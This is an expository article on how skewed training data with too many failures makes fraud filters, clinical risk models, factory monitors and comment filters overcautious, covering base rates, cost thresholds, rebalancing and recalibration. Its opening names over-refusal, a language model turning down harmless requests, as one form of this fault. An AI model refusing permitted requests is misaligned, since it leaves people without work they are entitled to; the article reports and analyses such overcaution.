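# Overcaution and hesitation in learned decision systems trained on too much failure data

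## How skewed training data changes a decision

Fraud filters learn from examples which payments to block, hospital risk models learn which patients to flag, language models learn which requests to refuse, and self-driving cars learn when to brake. All of them need *failure data*, which are examples of bad outcomes such as crashes, deaths, attacks, harmful requests and punished actions. A system trained without such examples is unlikely to recognise danger. Builders therefore often supply far more failures than the system will encounter in use, which can make it too cautious.

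*Overcaution* means stopping, refusing or raising an alarm more often than the real risks and consequences justify. It usually shows up as a *false alarm*, in which a system treats a harmless case as dangerous. When a language model turns down a harmless request, researchers call it *over-refusal*. *Hesitation* is a related fault in which a system delays, stalls, or switches back and forth between actions when the situation has not changed. A hesitant system can also make the opposite error to a false alarm, a *missed intervention*, in which it fails to act when action is needed.

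Suppose a factory installs a system that reads a machine's sensors before each run and either allows the run or halts the machine for inspection. About 2 runs in 100 end in a breakdown. The engineers are most interested in breakdowns, so they assemble a training set with as many breakdowns as good runs. This is a *skewed training set*, meaning that some kind of example is much more common, or is given more weight, in training than in use. The system learns the signs of trouble quite well, but it also learns that half of all runs fail. One morning the vibration is a little high, the system halts the machine, and the mechanic finds nothing wrong.

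The engineers got one number wrong, the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in the population where the system is used. It is 2% here, but 50% in the training set. Distinguishing two qualities of a predictive model helps explain why this error leads to the mechanic's visit. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones, whatever probabilities it gives them. It is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand runs a 10% risk of breakdown, about a hundred of them will end in one.

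A model can be well calibrated without being able to rank cases by risk. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the example of a forecast that assigns every case the same base-rate probability, which is perfectly calibrated but no help in making decisions. A model can also overstate every risk and still rank all the cases correctly. Such a model does harm as soon as someone attaches a *decision threshold* to it, the predicted probability above which a system stops, refuses or raises an alarm, because inflated probabilities cross the threshold when the true ones would not.

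The factory's problem is a case of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies these shifts by what changes. In one kind, the mix of inputs changes but each input still carries the same risk. In a second, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. In a third, only the frequency of the outcomes changes, while failures and successes each look as they did before. The survey calls this third kind label shift. Older work calls it prior shift, and a plainer name is *base-rate shift*.

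### How much caution is right

A system that stops for nothing is not necessarily making a mistake. Let p be the true probability of failure, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each counted as the extra cost over the right decision in the same case. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since it is wasted whenever the case was harmless. Going on has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping is the cheaper choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

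> p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the best decision threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived it for any table of costs with two outcomes and two actions, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the short form used here. If a missed breakdown costs the factory four times as much as a needless inspection, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The threshold does not depend on the base rate. The decision accounts for the base rate through p, and does so correctly only if p is accurate.

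Thresholds well below one half are common. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues explain in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) that doctors who treat everyone with at least a 10% risk accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Ling and Sheng mention airport security, where searching an innocent passenger does very little harm compared with letting a bomb on board.

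In biology, Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same argument to explain why evolved defences such as panic, vomiting and cough so often occur when they aren't needed. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee whenever the probability that a noise in the grass is a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse gets this threshold by dividing the calories used in fleeing by the harm from an attack. This is equivalent to the earlier formula, because the animal uses 100 calories to flee even when the lion is real. The extra loss from a miss is therefore 9,900, and 100 ÷ (100 + 9,900) is again 1%. He concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms and that this is normal. Strictly, that share applies only to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to mean a lion, so the overall share of false alarms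 will be lower, though it can still be very high.

Diagnosing overcaution requires knowing how bad a breakdown is compared with an inspection, as well as how many false alarms there were, and people may disagree about that comparison. An engineer who thinks a breakdown is a hundred times as bad as an inspection will set the threshold for halting near a 1% risk and will not consider a halt at a 9% risk excessive. A system is overcautious when it halts at risks below the threshold that the comparison supports. A skewed training set can make a system do this even if nobody has changed their mind about how bad each outcome is.

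### What the skew does to the odds

The effect is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of failure are p ÷ (1 − p), so that a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. In this form Bayes' rule is a multiplication. The odds of failure, once the system has seen an input, are

> (how much likelier the input is before a failure than before a success) × (odds of failure at the base rate)

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures what the input itself has to tell. A model that learns from a skewed training set estimates the same product, with the training set's base rate in place of the real one. Now divide the learned odds by the true odds. The likelihood ratio appears in both and cancels, which leaves

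> learned odds = true odds × (training odds ÷ real odds)

where "training odds" and "real odds" are the odds of failure at the two base rates. Every input, alarming or reassuring, has its odds multiplied by the same number.

The cancellation works only if failures look the same in training as in use, and successes do too. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), say this requires the people who collect the data to choose examples by outcome alone, not by the features of the input. Their version of the rule, which handles any number of outcomes, multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the old, then rescales the results to sum to one. Elkan proved the two-outcome version in 2001. Tasche, in a study of credit risk called *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (2025), notes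 that statisticians knew the special case for logistic regression by 1979.

In the factory, the real odds of a breakdown are 1 to 49 and the training odds are 1 to 1, so the skew multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 49 for every reading. A vibration reading might be five times as likely before a breakdown as before a good run.

| | In use | Learned from the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of breakdowns | 2% | 50% |
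| Odds before the reading | 1 to 49 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after the reading | 5 to 49 | 5 to 1 |
| Risk of breakdown | about 9% | about 83% |
| Best decision at a threshold of 0.2 | go on | halt |

The reading deserves some attention because it raises the risk from 2% to 9%, but it does not justify a halt. The threshold of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Starting from odds of 1 to 49, reaching that threshold takes a reading at least 12.25 times as likely before a breakdown as before a good run. The skewed system halts at any reading whose likelihood ratio is above one quarter, so it halts even on some readings that are evidence of a good run, as long as that evidence is weaker than four to one. Its threshold in real risk has fallen from 20% to about 0.5%.

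Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the ratio of failures to non-failures in the training set has the same effect on decisions as doubling the cost of a miss. The factory's system behaves exactly as a well-calibrated system would if a missed breakdown cost 196 times as much as an inspection, which is the engineers' own factor of 4 multiplied by the accidental 49.

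Skewing the data can thus be a legitimate way to express costs. Standard learning methods aim at accuracy and so in effect use a threshold of 0.5. Elkan's theorem gives the factor by which to multiply the number of harmless examples to make such a method behave as if it used a different threshold. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the factor is one quarter. The factory's engineers in effect used a factor of 1/49, only because equal numbers seemed natural, and then counted the cost of a miss a second time when they lowered the threshold to 0.2. Elkan advises leaving the training data as they are, estimating probabilities from them, and applying the costs explicitly when making each decision.

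Data with an unrepresentative base rate misleads the people testing a system as well as the system learning from it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's results on several pools of data. In two pools, the target was present in 100% and 82% of cases, and on average 95.5% of the alarms were correct. In another pool, where the target was present in 10.5% of cases, 18.3% of the alarms were correct. This is close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicts from the new base rate and the detector's false-positive rate of about 36%. The detector was just as prone to false alarms in the first two pools, but they contained few or no harmless cases, so a tester who saw only those results would overestimate its precision where the target is rarer.

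### Why builders skew the data, and how to undo it

People *rebalance* training data, making rare outcomes appear as often as common ones, because a learner that simply minimises its errors can do very well by never predicting a rare failure. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mammography data for which researchers invented SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial examples of the rare outcome by interpolating between real ones. In those data 97.68% of the cases were negative, and a decision tree reached an accuracy of about 97%, slightly worse than a rule that always answers no. Rebalancing is a natural reaction to such a result, and by November 2026 more than 34,000 works had cited the SMOTE paper.

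Builders also overrepresent failures in training data to save money. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, worked with 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. Because the wars contain nearly all the information, they showed that a researcher can collect every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, lose little precision, and save up to 99% of the cost of collection. They also warn that when failures are few, ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate their probability, even with thousands of records. A builder who adds failures to the training set is therefore often responding to a real problem.

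But King and Zeng recommend such sampling only together with a correction. In the factory example, the skew multiplies the odds in every prediction by 49, which adds ln 49, or about 3.89, to the log-odds. The engineers can subtract this constant without retraining the system. The skewed system gives the vibration reading odds of 5 to 1, or log-odds of 1.61. Subtracting 3.89 leaves −2.28, which corresponds to a risk of about 9%. The engineers could also leave the predictions alone and raise the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.92, which yields the same decisions.

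Those who can still retrain the model can weight the examples instead. Each breakdown then counts as 0.04 of an example and each good run as 1.96, which restores the real proportions. King and Zeng find that subtraction uses the data slightly better when the model has the right form, but that weighting works better when it doesn't.

Saerens and colleagues measured how much the correction improves accuracy. They trained small neural networks on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes, then tested them on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of cases. At 10%, the uncorrected networks classified 90.1% of cases correctly and the corrected ones 94.0%. At 50%, the same proportion as in training, there was no gain. On three sets of medical records, with networks trained on equal numbers of each class and a test base rate of 20%, the correction raised accuracy by about one to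 eleven percentage points. Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so these gains don't directly show how many needless alarms the correction would prevent at a threshold based on how bad each error is.

The correction needs the real base rate, which is often unknown and may change after training. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank whose model sorts customers' messages and passes a message to a human when its confidence is below 90%. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. The model and the threshold are unchanged, but a message scored at 90% may no longer have the same chance of being sorted correctly as when the bank chose that threshold.

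Saerens and colleagues proposed a loop that estimates the base rate in a new setting without labelled data from it. The loop starts with the training base rate as its estimate, uses it to correct the original predictions on the new data, and takes the average of the corrected predictions as a better estimate. It repeats this, correcting the original predictions each time, until the estimate stops changing. Five rounds were enough in their artificial tests. When the true rate was 10%, the loop's estimate was 14.7%, still somewhat biased towards the training set's 50%. Accuracy was 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved when the true rate was known.

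The method is still in use, but newer work has made its limits clearer. Iqbal and colleagues tried it on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options its user supplies. Jev was not trained on the user's task, so there is no training base rate to correct from, and the researchers used the average of its own predictions instead. Under shifted base rates, the method reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks where the error had been largest. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced it much more. They also found that moderate shifts did less damage than the calibration errors these models already had, so a bad probability is not always due to the base rate.

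When a few labelled cases are available, the simplest repair is to fit the constant directly. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds a single number to all log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk in a small pilot sample equals the share of bad outcomes observed there. If people know only a range for the base rate, Flores and colleagues recommend judging a model by its average performance across that range.

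The correction moves every prediction in the same direction without changing their order, so it does not affect discrimination, as measured by AUC. Tasche uses this to test for other changes, since a difference between the AUC in training and the AUC in use means that something besides the base rate has changed. He also shows that the new base rate alone does not determine how to correct a model, because many transformations produce the right average. Subtracting a constant is correct only if failures and successes each look the same as before. People sometimes assume this without checking it, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), which studies cases where inputs and base rates change together, attributes the assumption's popularity to its intuitive appeal and ease of computation.

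### Four ways in which experience can be skewed

Overcaution is easy to fix when the only problem with the training data is that it contains too many failures. The system has still learned the right signs of danger and their right relative weights, so adjusting the result by a single constant is enough. Other flaws in the training data can produce similar behaviour that this adjustment does not fix.

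The training data may lack harmless cases that resemble dangerous ones. Suppose the factory's engineers took their good runs only from the night shift, when no forklifts pass the machine. Vibration from forklifts then never appears in a good run, and the data might show vibration as fifty times likelier before a breakdown than in a good run, when the true figure is five. Even after subtracting ln 49, the system still puts the risk at about 50% when it detects vibration, so it still halts. The likelihood ratio itself is wrong, and adjusting the outputs can't make up for the missing cases. King and Zeng warn of this with a medical example, in which a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients also differ in that they sought care, found a specialist and had the right tests, and a model may take those differences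 for signs of cancer. One remedy is to draw the healthy group from people who had the same test and turned out not to have the disease.

Some failures could not have been avoided by any action. For example, some of the factory's breakdowns may come from a bearing that has already cracked, where the repair costs the same whether the machine halts now or fails an hour later. The extra cost of a miss, M in the threshold formula, is then zero, and the threshold rises to 1, so that danger never justifies stopping. Elkan treats this as a degenerate case in which the best policy is to ignore the warning. (A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which an agent chooses an action in each situation.) The difference is hidden if cracked bearings are labelled "breakdown" in the training set, like every other failure. The system may predict such failures perfectly, with excellent calibration, and still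 be overcautious, because the decision depends on how much stopping would have helped.

The last kind of skew arises after training, when a system that learns by acting stops acting after a failure and so gets no further data. If it halts at every sign of vibration, it never completes a run with vibration and cannot learn that most of those runs would have gone well. A reckless system soon discovers its mistake because it keeps running the machine. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) presents a mathematical model of animals that learn optimally. In the model, 11.1% of animals in a safe environment wrongly concluded that it was dangerous, while only 0.2% made the reverse error.

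Calling a system with such a history traumatised is an analogy about behaviour, based on avoidance that follows bad experiences and outlasts the danger. Neither Bayes' rule nor the threshold formula includes anything about feelings, and Meacham and Bergstrom, whose subject *is* anxiety, say that they do not aim to explain particular disorders such as post-traumatic stress. The analogy also hides a practical difference between the kinds of skew. Correcting an inflated base rate in the factory's system takes only a subtraction and no new experience, whereas a system that has never encountered a harmless forklift needs examples of one.

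## Clinical risk models trained on rebalanced patient data

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event, such as death in intensive care. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to refer, operate on or watch closely. Most of these events are rare, and modellers often rebalance their patient records before training. Medicine is therefore a good place to study the effect of an inflated base rate on its own, because researchers can train one model on the real proportions and another on a rebalanced version of the same records, then test both on patient data they have not rebalanced.

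*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviews models that predict the outcomes of operations. The rarer outcome made up less than 20% of cases in 131 studies and less than 5% in 77 of them. Forty-five studies rebalanced the data. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled papers that apply SMOTE or similar methods to practical problems, and medicine was the largest field, with 106 of 289 papers. Of the 110 papers they obtained in full, only two checked calibration, and 46 reported results on test data that the researchers had also rebalanced. Such a test has the same inflated base rate as the training set, so it hides any overestimation of risk that rebalancing causes.

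### Three ways to balance patient records

Developers usually rebalance data because a model trained on the real proportions seems to miss almost every patient who has the event it should predict. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated patients of whom 1% had the event, and trained logistic regression on them with a decision threshold of 0.5. The model's median *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the event whom it flagged, was 0%. Its median *specificity*, the share of patients without the event whom it did not flag, was 100%. The model hardly ever predicted a risk above 50%, which was correct because hardly any patient had a risk that high.

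They illustrate the three common remedies with 100 patients who had the event and 1,900 who did not. *Random undersampling* discards 1,800 of the patients without the event, chosen at random, and trains on the remaining 200. *Random oversampling* keeps everyone and draws repeatedly from the 100 patients with the event until there are 1,900 such records, so that each of these patients appears about 19 times. SMOTE also brings the rare group up to 1,900, but with invented patients. It picks a real patient with the event, finds the five most similar patients who also had it, chooses one of them at random, and places a new patient somewhere on the line between the two:

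> new patient = first patient + λ × (second patient − first patient)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the first woman is 40 with a tumour 60 mm across, the second is 48 with one of 80 mm, and λ is 0.25, then the new "patient" is 42 with a tumour of 65 mm. SMOTE labels her tumour malignant because both of the others were.

Each method has drawbacks besides changing the base rate. Undersampling discards most of the data on healthy patients. Oversampling adds no new information, and a flexible model may memorise the duplicated records. SMOTE produces more varied records, but interpolating between laboratory values or categories can create a patient who could not exist.

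### What happened to the cancer predictions

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues supplemented their simulations with a case study that much of the later work builds on. They used records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The model estimated the probability of malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of small growths projecting into it. A doctor might use such an estimate to decide whether to send a woman to a specialist cancer surgeon. They trained logistic regression on 2,695 of the women, with and without each kind of rebalancing, and tested it on the other 674.

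Rebalancing barely changed discrimination, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 for every version. The measure of calibration was the *calibration intercept*, the number that must be added to all of a model's log-odds to make its average prediction match the share of events in the test set. Zero is ideal, and a negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high. The intercept was about 0.06 for the model trained on the real proportions, but after rebalancing it ranged from −1.32 with SMOTE to −1.50 with undersampling.

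The odds-shift formula predicts this almost exactly. The training set had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones, so balancing them multiplies the odds of cancer by 2,177 ÷ 518, or about 4.2. Correcting for that requires an intercept of −ln 4.2, or −1.44. The original model was already off by 0.06, and adding this gives −1.38, which is within the observed range. For a woman whose real risk is 10%, the rebalanced model's estimate would be about 32%.

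The simulations show the same pattern at other base rates. For events that affect 30%, 10% and 1% of patients, the formula gives intercepts of −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60. The median intercepts after rebalancing were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5. Rebalancing therefore distorts the probabilities most for the rarest events, where modellers are most inclined to use it.

Inflated probabilities matter only if they change what doctors do. *Net benefit* is a way to put a value on the resulting decisions. It counts the patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment, subtracts a penalty for each patient it selects needlessly, and divides by the total number of patients:

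> net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ number of patients

Here t is the decision threshold, which sets the penalty for unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 10%, each unnecessary treatment subtracts one ninth as much as a necessary one adds. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a model must have a net benefit above zero to be useful.

The rebalanced cancer models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above. A doctor who meant to refer women at a 30% risk would have referred them at a real risk of about 9%. The published error rates allow a check at a threshold of 0.5, where a needless referral counts as much as a correct one. The test set had 140 malignant and 534 benign tumours. Even with the best sensitivity (75%) and the best specificity (78%) that any rebalanced model reached, there would be 105 correct referrals and about 117 needless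 ones, for a net benefit of −0.02. The model trained on the real proportions made about 43 correct referrals and 21 needless ones, for a net benefit of +0.03. It missed many more cancers, as expected when only women with an estimated risk of at least 50% are referred.

### The same test on ten sets of patients

A result from one dataset and one simple kind of model might not hold for others. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical prediction problems, most of them from published work, changing only the balance of the training data. In several cases, the original developers helped. The data covered 605,842 patients in all, and the outcomes affected between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

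The median change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. Lower scores are better, and these increases are large, given that a model predicting 10% for every patient scores only 0.09 when 10% of patients have the outcome.

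The table gives the full results for two of the models. The *slope* measures whether predictions are too extreme (below 1) or not extreme enough (above 1). PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against sensitivity. A model with no skill has a PR-AUC equal to the base rate of the outcome it predicts.

| Model | Training data | AUC | PR-AUC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
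|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked heart arteries, logistic regression | original | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.089 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| | oversampled | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.201 | −2.08 | 0.98 |
| | undersampled | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.212 | −2.12 | 0.90 |
| | SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.198 | −2.05 | 0.90 |
| Survival in sepsis, gradient boosting | original | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.067 | −0.46 | 1.19 |
| | oversampled | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.225 | 2.53 | 1.18 |
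| | undersampled | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.226 | 2.54 | 1.12 |
| | SMOTE | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.225 | 2.54 | 1.16 |

In the heart data, 11.1% of patients had a blocked artery, so the formula predicts an intercept of −2.08. The intercepts of all three rebalanced models were within 0.04 of that.

The sepsis model also overestimated the risk of death, but its intercepts are positive because it predicts survival, the outcome of 92.6% of the hospital admissions. (Its PR-AUC of 0.97 is therefore only a little above the no-skill value, though the same score would be astonishing for predicting the 7.4% who died.) Balancing the data made survivors rarer in training than in the hospital, so the model underestimated everyone's chance of living. Its odds of death were about 12.5 times too high, and a patient with the average 7.4% risk of dying would appear to have a risk of 50%. By the formula, the intercept should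 be +2.53.

In one case rebalancing did improve the ranking. The task was to predict which of 3.7 million glucose readings in intensive care would be dangerously low; 1.85% were. Undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91. Andersen and colleagues suggest that in such a large dataset, removing most of the normal readings may have improved the forest's decision trees. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and the PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

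Several other results do not fit the formula, and some of these mismatches may be due more to the data than to rebalancing. A model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 before any rebalancing, as though its training procedure already gave the rare deaths extra weight. For weeks with too much low blood sugar, which reportedly made up 9.6% of the data, the formula predicts −2.24, but one model's intercepts were only about −1. The reported base rate is doubtful, because predicting 9.6% for every week would give a Brier score of 0.087, yet the original model had a worse score of 0.138 while appearing well calibrated. A base rate nearer 30% in the test weeks would explain both that score and the smaller shift. In a study of diabetes among Pima women, an undersampled model had an intercept of +0.62 where the formula gives −0.62, which looks like a missing minus sign.

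Flexible models trained on copied or invented patients can shift less than the formula predicts. Andersen and colleagues predicted death in intensive care within 48 hours using gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The formula predicts an intercept of −3.03. Undersampling gave −3.16, but oversampling gave only −0.91 and SMOTE −0.36. A likely reason is that the trees can draw a tight boundary around each cluster of copies, so the extra deaths raise the predicted risk only for patients who closely resemble them. The sepsis model also used gradient boosting and shifted by the full amount, but its only inputs were age, sex and the number of earlier episodes. Thousands of survivors and non-survivors must have looked identical, so the trees could not set the copies apart.

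### The case for rebalancing

Rebalancing makes a model catch more cases if the threshold stays at 0.5. In the ovarian study, standard logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% on the original data and about 70% or more after rebalancing, while specificity fell from 96% to between 74% and 78%. That may well be the better tradeoff for a disease where missed cases cause serious harm.

Lowering the decision threshold achieves the same thing as rebalancing the data. Multiplying every woman's odds of malignancy by 4.2 and using a 50% threshold selects the same women as leaving the odds unchanged and using a threshold of 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues applied the 19.2% threshold to the original model, its sensitivity and specificity were in the same range as those of the rebalanced models. The advantage of keeping the original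 model is that doctors can still use it to tell a woman her risk, and a hospital with other priorities can choose a different threshold.

Intharah and colleagues compared the two approaches on 110 datasets from many fields. SMOTE beat training without resampling in 83.5% of the pairings of a dataset with a learning method when decisions were scored by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, but in only 49.7% when scored by AUC. For the two strongest learning methods, choosing a better threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on the geometric mean by about 0.04. They also review an older benchmark of 104 datasets with results more favourable to SMOTE. It raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881, an improvement that changing the threshold could not produce. But that benchmark left out the stronger methods, such as forests and boosting, that most modellers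 would now choose.

The best recent evidence for rebalancing comes from Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*. They chose the best threshold for each model, so a shifted threshold cannot explain their results. Their main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. For predicting deaths in intensive care, giving the rare cases more weight raised the F1 of a random forest from 0.755 to 0.770. For identifying sentences that describe a drug's side effects, oversampling raised the F1 of BERT, a neural language model, from 0.743 to 0.780. Logistic regression got worse with every rebalancing method, and so did every model they trained on undersampled data.

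These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, as the BERT scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03 over five repetitions. The forest's AUC did not change, and BERT's fell from 0.970 to 0.953 with oversampling. Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results do not conflict with those of Andersen and colleagues. A modeller who only needs a yes-or-no answer from a complex model may gain a little from oversampling or weighting, but has no reason to trust the resulting model's probabilities.

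### How far recalibration repairs the damage

If rebalancing only multiplied the odds, subtracting a constant from the log-odds would undo it. This nearly works for logistic regression. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, refitting the intercept on the original, unbalanced training data brought the median back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The one exception was a model with 24 predictors. Undersampling had left it with about 25 patients of each kind, too few to fit an ordinary logistic regression at all.

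Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested the same correction on six learning methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 situations, with 2,000 datasets for each, and rebalanced the training data in four ways. Two of the methods rebalance internally by default. With events in 20% of patients, these two overestimated risk, with intercepts of −1.27 and −1.30, close to the −1.39 that the formula predicts. Almost every other rebalanced model overestimated risk as well. Random forests with oversampling did not in the simulations, but they did when the researchers repeated the test on 34,098 intensive care patients, of whom 17% died within 90 days.

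Refitting the intercept set it to zero every time, as it had to, because Carriero and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same patients. Refitting did not change the slope, which oversampling and SMOTE had often damaged too. For example, a diabetes neural network trained with SMOTE and tested by Andersen and colleagues had a slope of 0.62. If it gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differ only about fourfold. Refitting the intercept can't fix that, because the model overstates the differences between patients as well as the average risk.

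Carriero and colleagues found that, even after the repair, rebalanced models were rarely better calibrated than the same kind of model trained on the original data. The exceptions were all random forests or support vector machines (an older method that separates the two groups with a boundary). Undersampling sometimes slightly improved both, including how well they ranked patients, and oversampling sometimes improved the random forests.

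More flexible recalibration works better. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, only one of them about a disease. He measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between prediction and outcome in each. The error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Recalibrating the SMOTE models on examples kept out of training reduced their error to 0.021 with *Platt scaling*, which adjusts the slope as well as the intercept, and to 0.025 with *isotonic regression*, which can fit any curve that never falls.

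Both figures are better than the 0.052 of the models trained without resampling, but Liu did not recalibrate those models. The comparison shows that recalibration works, but not whether SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. SMOTE had also raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because 30% of the training data was set aside for the scaling.

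Subtracting the constant, by contrast, failed on the SMOTE models. For gradient boosting, it raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096 and more than doubled the error on one dataset. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are. In the intensive care study by Andersen and colleagues, the SMOTE model needed a correction of only −0.36, so subtracting the formula's 3.03 would have turned a slight overestimate of the risk of death into a severe underestimate. The formula is reliable for undersampling, and for simple models under any of the three methods, but for flexible models trained on synthetic patients the correction has to be estimated from data.

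In Liu's most dramatic result, undersampling a dataset with 70 ordinary cases for each rare one raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. The inflated base rate in the balanced sample is enough on its own to account for this increase. A model that learned only the sample's proportions would predict 50% for everyone when the true figure is 1.4%, an error of nearly 0.49. Liu attributes the increase mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 examples, because a control model trained on an equally small random sample did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the control had the same inflated base rate.

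### No count of needless treatments

These experiments show that rebalancing raises predicted risks, and by how much, but they do not test how the higher predictions affect care. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that a model that exaggerates the risk of cancer may lead doctors to refer women for specialist surgery too readily. Net benefit quantifies this harm, but it is calculated from past patients, all of whom had already had an operation because only the removed tissue could show whether a tumour was malignant. The records therefore cannot show how many women would have avoided surgery with a better model. Doctors may also discount a predicted risk that seems too high, or learn to ignore the model altogether.

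Intharah and colleagues looked for studies comparing decisions made with and without a SMOTE-trained model, and found none. Of the 110 applications they read in full, six tested the model on data from another source, and none reported results from actual use. In a search for studies of harm, they found 14 that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found that oversampling made calibration worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results. Under TRIPOD+AI, the current reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers who rebalance should explain why and how, and report any recalibration afterwards. This reporting will make inflated risks easier to spot in published papers, but measuring their effect on patients would take a trial in which some doctors see the rebalanced model's estimates and others see the original's.

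## Filters and cameras that take harmless inputs for hostile ones

Unlike the modellers in the hospital studies, who knew exactly how they had changed their data, people who use a comment filter or a security camera rarely know what its developer trained it on. Its mistakes can also be harder to explain than a uniformly inflated risk. A filter may score most comments correctly but flag nearly every one that contains a certain word, because that word appeared mainly in abusive training examples. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds of every comment won't fix an error tied to one word. Researchers have tested the cause for some text filters by retraining them on different data. Nobody has published such a test for the gun detector that some American schools attach to their cameras, and its developer has disclosed little about the training data.

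### Identity words in comment filters

Websites use toxicity filters to remove abusive comments or send them to a moderator. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was unpleasant enough to make people leave a discussion. Early filters trained on these comments gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

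The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. The last column shows the share of comments with each word that were toxic, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that the training set had about the same base rate.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic share of comments with the word |
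|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

By these figures, about 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of them were toxic. A filter that considered only that word would be correct to assign a 58% probability of toxicity. The rest of the sentence ought to lower that probability, but the filter had only about 270 harmless comments from which to learn how people ordinarily use "gay", and only about 40 for "queer". Dixon and colleagues explain that with so few examples, training doesn't penalise a model for treating the word itself as a sign of abuse.

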